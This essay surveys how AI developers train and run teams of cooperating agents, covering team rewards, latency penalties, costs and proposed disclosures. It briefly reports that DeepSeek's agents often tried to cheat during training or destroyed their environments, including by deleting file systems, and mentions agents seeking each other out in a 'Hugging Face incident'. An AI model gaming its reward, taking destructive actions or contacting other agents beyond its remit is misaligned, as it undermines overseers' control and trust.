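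These swarms often do work that requires little cooperation between workers. In one of Moonshot AI's examples, the swarm finds the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. A worker researching gardening videos has nothing to tell one researching chess. Training the workers on such tasks might make them better at searching, but it would give them few chances to learn to cooperate. K2.6 also came with a preview of coordination between agents from different vendors, but Moonshot can't train another company's agents.

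Moonshot has since released Kimi K3. The company froze the workers in K2.5 and K2.6 for practical reasons that a better method could remove, so it may have trained K3 differently.

### DeepSeek's team reward

Zarov and colleagues write that DeepSeek adds a collaboration bonus and a latency penalty to a team's outcome reward. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), confirms this but describes the experiments as preliminary.

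In DeepSeek's Agent Team mode, a lead agent creates named teammates that last for the whole task. A teammate can start with an empty context or with a copy of what the lead has done so far. The agents message each other, keep a shared list of who is doing what, and edit one shared set of files, so each sees the others' changes immediately. Only the lead can interrupt another agent. This setup is more like an office than Moonshot's swarm, in which each worker returns a single message when it finishes.

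The reward combines performance on the task, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for slowness. DeepSeek doesn't use a clock for the penalty, because the time an attempt takes depends partly on how busy the servers are. It calculates a *derived latency*, which, like Moonshot's critical steps, counts only the longest chain of dependent events:

$$L = \max_{p} \sum_{e \in p} \left(\frac{n_e^{\text{read}}}{v_{\text{read}}} + \frac{n_e^{\text{write}}}{v_{\text{write}}} + t_e\right)$$

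Here $p$ is one such chain and $e$ is an event in it. The $n_e$ are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes in that event, the $v$ are fixed speeds, and $t_e$ is the measured running time of any tools.

Suppose the bus team's orchestrator plans for 1 minute and needs 2 minutes at the end to write the report. The price worker takes 5 minutes. The maintenance worker has 6 minutes of work, 4 of which require the battery prices. If the price worker sends those prices only when it has finished, the longest chain takes 1 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 12 minutes. If it sends them after 3 minutes, the longest chain takes 10. The agents do 14 minutes of work either way, so the penalty rewards sharing results early.

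Which agent learns this lesson depends on whose tokens the trainer uses to update the model. If only the lead learns, it will start asking for early figures in its briefs. If the teammates learn too, the price worker may start sending them unasked. DeepSeek's description of the training documents a reward for the team's result but doesn't specify which agents learned from it, so it is an inference that the workers did.

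It is also unclear whether any of this training went into the released model. In the last stage of DeepSeek's process, one model learns to match the predictions of more than 40 teacher models, each chosen for a particular area. If a team-trained model was among the teachers, the released model would have learned teamwork indirectly from it. In announcing the release on 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) credited larger-scale reinforcement learning with part of the improvement but didn't mention teams.

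Unlike Moonshot, DeepSeek also gives a collaboration bonus for messages between agents, and its description doesn't mention phasing the bonus out. A model trained this way might contact other agents because training rewarded contact itself. If DeepSeek's agents ever sought each other out as OpenAI's did in July, the bonus would be an obvious possible cause.

DeepSeek compared its best team set-ups with its best single agents on two programming tests. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. FrontierSWE v2 consists of larger software projects.

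| Test | Time limit | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 1 hour | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| ProgramBench | 8 hours | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 1 hour | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 20 hours | 28.2% | 32.9% |

The team's lead was larger at the longer time limit on both tests, which is a reason to use teams on long tasks. But the results don't show that the training worked, because a team can write far more text than one agent in the same number of hours, and DeepSeek gives no score for the same team before team training.

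### OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2026, Zhang found that public material on two programming assistants, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, described how their agents run in parallel but did not disclose whether either company trains models to coordinate. OpenAI later answered part of that question in its report on the Hugging Face incident. It disclosed the collaboration tool, but not whose score the reward depends on or whether the subagents also learn.

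OpenAI's largest known team worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents that could message others in their group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Earlier, nearly 100 agents had spent about 50 hours on a related problem about fluids without viscosity.

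The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or one message for roughly every 48,000 tokens. They evidently did most of their writing alone, though a single message can reach many readers. OpenAI's researchers also did some of the orchestrating. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. Nobody attempted the problem with a single agent, as Zarov and colleagues point out, so it is hard to say how much the teamwork contributed.

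The model was still in training at the time, but that does not by itself make this team training. OpenAI had begun training it on 28 August, launched the agents on 1 September, and switched them to a newer version partway through. OpenAI's account describes how the agents ran, and contains no sign that their work on the problem was used to update the weights or that the model had practised in groups of this size.

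Anthropic has likewise published more about running teams than about training them. It added agent teams to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to heise online's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.6 with Agent Teams*. In the model's system card, which describes its tests, Anthropic reports that a team scored 86.6% on BrowseComp, the set of difficult research questions that Moonshot also used. The best single agent scored 83.7%.

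According to Zarov and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes Anthropic's tests of teams of one to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks. Scores rose with team size, but by less and less. On one set of tasks, writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, a hundred agents with only messaging tools organized themselves into two tiers, with about a dozen acting as deputies between the lead and the other agents. On a task about a knowledge base, agents running the same model kept a flat structure.

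Zarov and colleagues contrast Opus 5.5, which formed a hierarchy within a single task with its weights fixed, with Avalon-M1, whose agents came to form hierarchies over the course of training. The contrast is clear-cut only if Opus 5.5 had no earlier team training, since fixed weights can retain habits from earlier training. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents much as OpenAI does, which is plausible but still an inference.

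A company can run a large team without training its own model. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had organised hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models into planners, workers and judges to build a web browser.

### Why developers would train whole teams

The clearest benefit of using a team is that it saves time. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to produce the 130 billion tokens that went into the Navier–Stokes work. Most tasks are far smaller, but a team can also help when a job would take one agent two days and the customer wants it by the evening. With the same number of tokens, Avalon-M1's teams reached about the same average scores as a single agent in roughly a third of the calculated time.

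Developers can use a team without training it, so they also need a reason to think that training would help. The best evidence comes from cases where untrained, or possibly untrained, teams struggle. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation of diminishing returns beyond a handful of teammates. When Nicholas Carlini had sixteen copies of Claude build a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, adding agents stopped helping once they all hit the same bug. OpenAI advises against using subagents for work in which they must often change the same files. Agents that share one set of files, as DeepSeek's do, are attempting this kind of work, so training has a lot of room to improve them.

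In a more direct comparison, Zarov and colleagues put two other models of broadly similar size into Avalon-M1's team structure. Each did worse than it had alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, while Avalon-M1 did better with the team structure than alone on 12 of 16. This suggests that a team structure can hurt a model that hasn't learned to use it. But Avalon-M1 was also trained on the particular set of tools used in the comparison, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with those tools rather than with teamwork.

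Developers can also start training teams without intending to. DeepSeek now trains its model inside several harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), including Claude Code, which has built-in subagents. If a trainer leaves such a feature switched on, the model will learn to delegate whenever delegating raises the score. The trainer then only has to decide what to do with the text the subagents wrote.

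### What stands in the way

**Noise.** Earlier, a team of nine needed 900 rollouts for the trainer to notice a modest improvement in one member's habits. On the same assumptions, a team of $n$ needs $100n$ rollouts with $n$ agents in each, so the total number of agent runs is

$$100n \times n = 100n^2$$

That comes to 8,100 runs for nine agents, a million for 100, and ten billion for 10,000. Sharing weights reduces these numbers mainly for habits that every agent needs. Zarov and colleagues point to two more sources of noise: episodes can run to millions of tokens, and the training mix is so varied that each kind of task gets only a small part of every update. They found that a flat advantage worked well enough for up to nine agents, but say it is unclear whether it would work for hundreds.

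**The cost of rollouts.** OpenAI executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier and weaker model. Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that. Avalon-M1's trainers compared 16 attempts at each request, which for attempts of this size would cost $104 million for one problem in one update. OpenAI's own costs are presumably well below its prices, but not far enough below to make training this way sensible.

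Developers will therefore probably train models in small teams and run them in large ones. A model that learned to cooperate in groups of ten could be copied 10,000 times the next day. The last of the five stages might then never arrive, or might not matter much. The behaviour of very large teams would depend on how training in small teams carries over.

**Infrastructure.** DeepSeek's latest training needed millions of simultaneous *sandboxes*, isolated environments in which agents can run code. Some attempts take far longer than others, so DeepSeek keeps updating the model while the long ones are still running. A long attempt therefore contains text from several versions of the weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes leaving tokens out of the update once they are too old.

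This remedy could work badly for teams. In a five-hour attempt, the oldest tokens are the orchestrator's plan and first briefs, so the trainer would discard the decisions it most needs to teach. Sharing an environment also causes trouble. An attempt that crashes its environment counts as failed, so one careless agent can make the whole team fail. DeepSeek's agents often tried to cheat or accidentally broke the systems they were running on, in some cases by deleting the file system.

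**Better single agents.** Zarov and colleagues cite a comparison of 260 configurations by Kim and colleagues (2026), in which coordination helped less as the single agent got stronger. The Opus 4.6 team's lead of under three points over a single agent on BrowseComp fits that pattern. Stronger models could also remove the need for team training, since they may coordinate well from instructions alone, as Zeng and colleagues' larger models seemed to. DeepSeek's results point the other way for long projects, where its teams' lead was larger at the longer deadline. Developers keep giving their models longer tasks as the models improve, so teams may well stay useful for the hardest tasks the models can do.

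OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 because of safety concerns. A pause of a few weeks delays team training but doesn't change developers' incentives to pursue it. The Hugging Face incident gives them a particular reason to be careful with training that rewards communication between agents. Still, OpenAI had thousands of copies of a new model working together within days of starting to train it on 28 August.

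### How soon

Public statements about timing tend to be about what teams will do, with little on how developers will train them. For example, Fortune reported that Cursor and OpenAI both foresaw a near future in which AI takes on entire projects. Any dates for training have to be estimated from the pace so far and what each next step would require.

Leading developers have already reached two of the five stages, and may have reached the third. OpenAI and DeepSeek both reward their models for working in teams. If the workers run on the weights being trained, the trainer already has their text when it computes the update, so a developer has to choose to leave it out. Moonshot did leave it out, but Avalon-M1's trainers have since managed joint training on a model with 120 billion parameters. At least one leading developer will very likely be training workers on the team's result by the end of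 2027, whether or not this becomes public.

Whether developers will train teams only on a single collective signal is harder to predict. The method is simple, and Zarov and colleagues plan to release their weights and training environments, so other groups can soon try it. But developers mainly want a team that performs well, and they have no particular reason to use only a team reward. DeepSeek has already added a bonus and a penalty. Frontier developers therefore seem more likely to combine a team reward with other incentives.

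Joint training of hundreds of agents would need much cheaper rollouts or a better way to assign credit. It could be years away, and developers may never find it worth the money.

### Disclosures that would settle each stage

Developers could remove most of this uncertainty with a few sentences in a system card:

- For an orchestrator trained to delegate, they could publish its score before and after training with the same workers.
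- For a collaboration tool, they could say whether an agent that uses it is rewarded for its own result, for the team's, or for a mixture.
- For the workers, the important facts are whether their tokens enter the update and which version of the weights they run on.
- To establish training on a single collective signal, a developer would have to say whether every member gets the same advantage, list any bonuses or penalties for individual agents, and give the share of reinforcement learning that takes place in teams.
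- For very large teams, they could give the largest number of agents in a training rollout separately from the largest number in use.

Moonshot has published which agents it trained in Kimi K2.5 and what it rewarded them for, so a commercial developer can evidently answer at least some of these questions.
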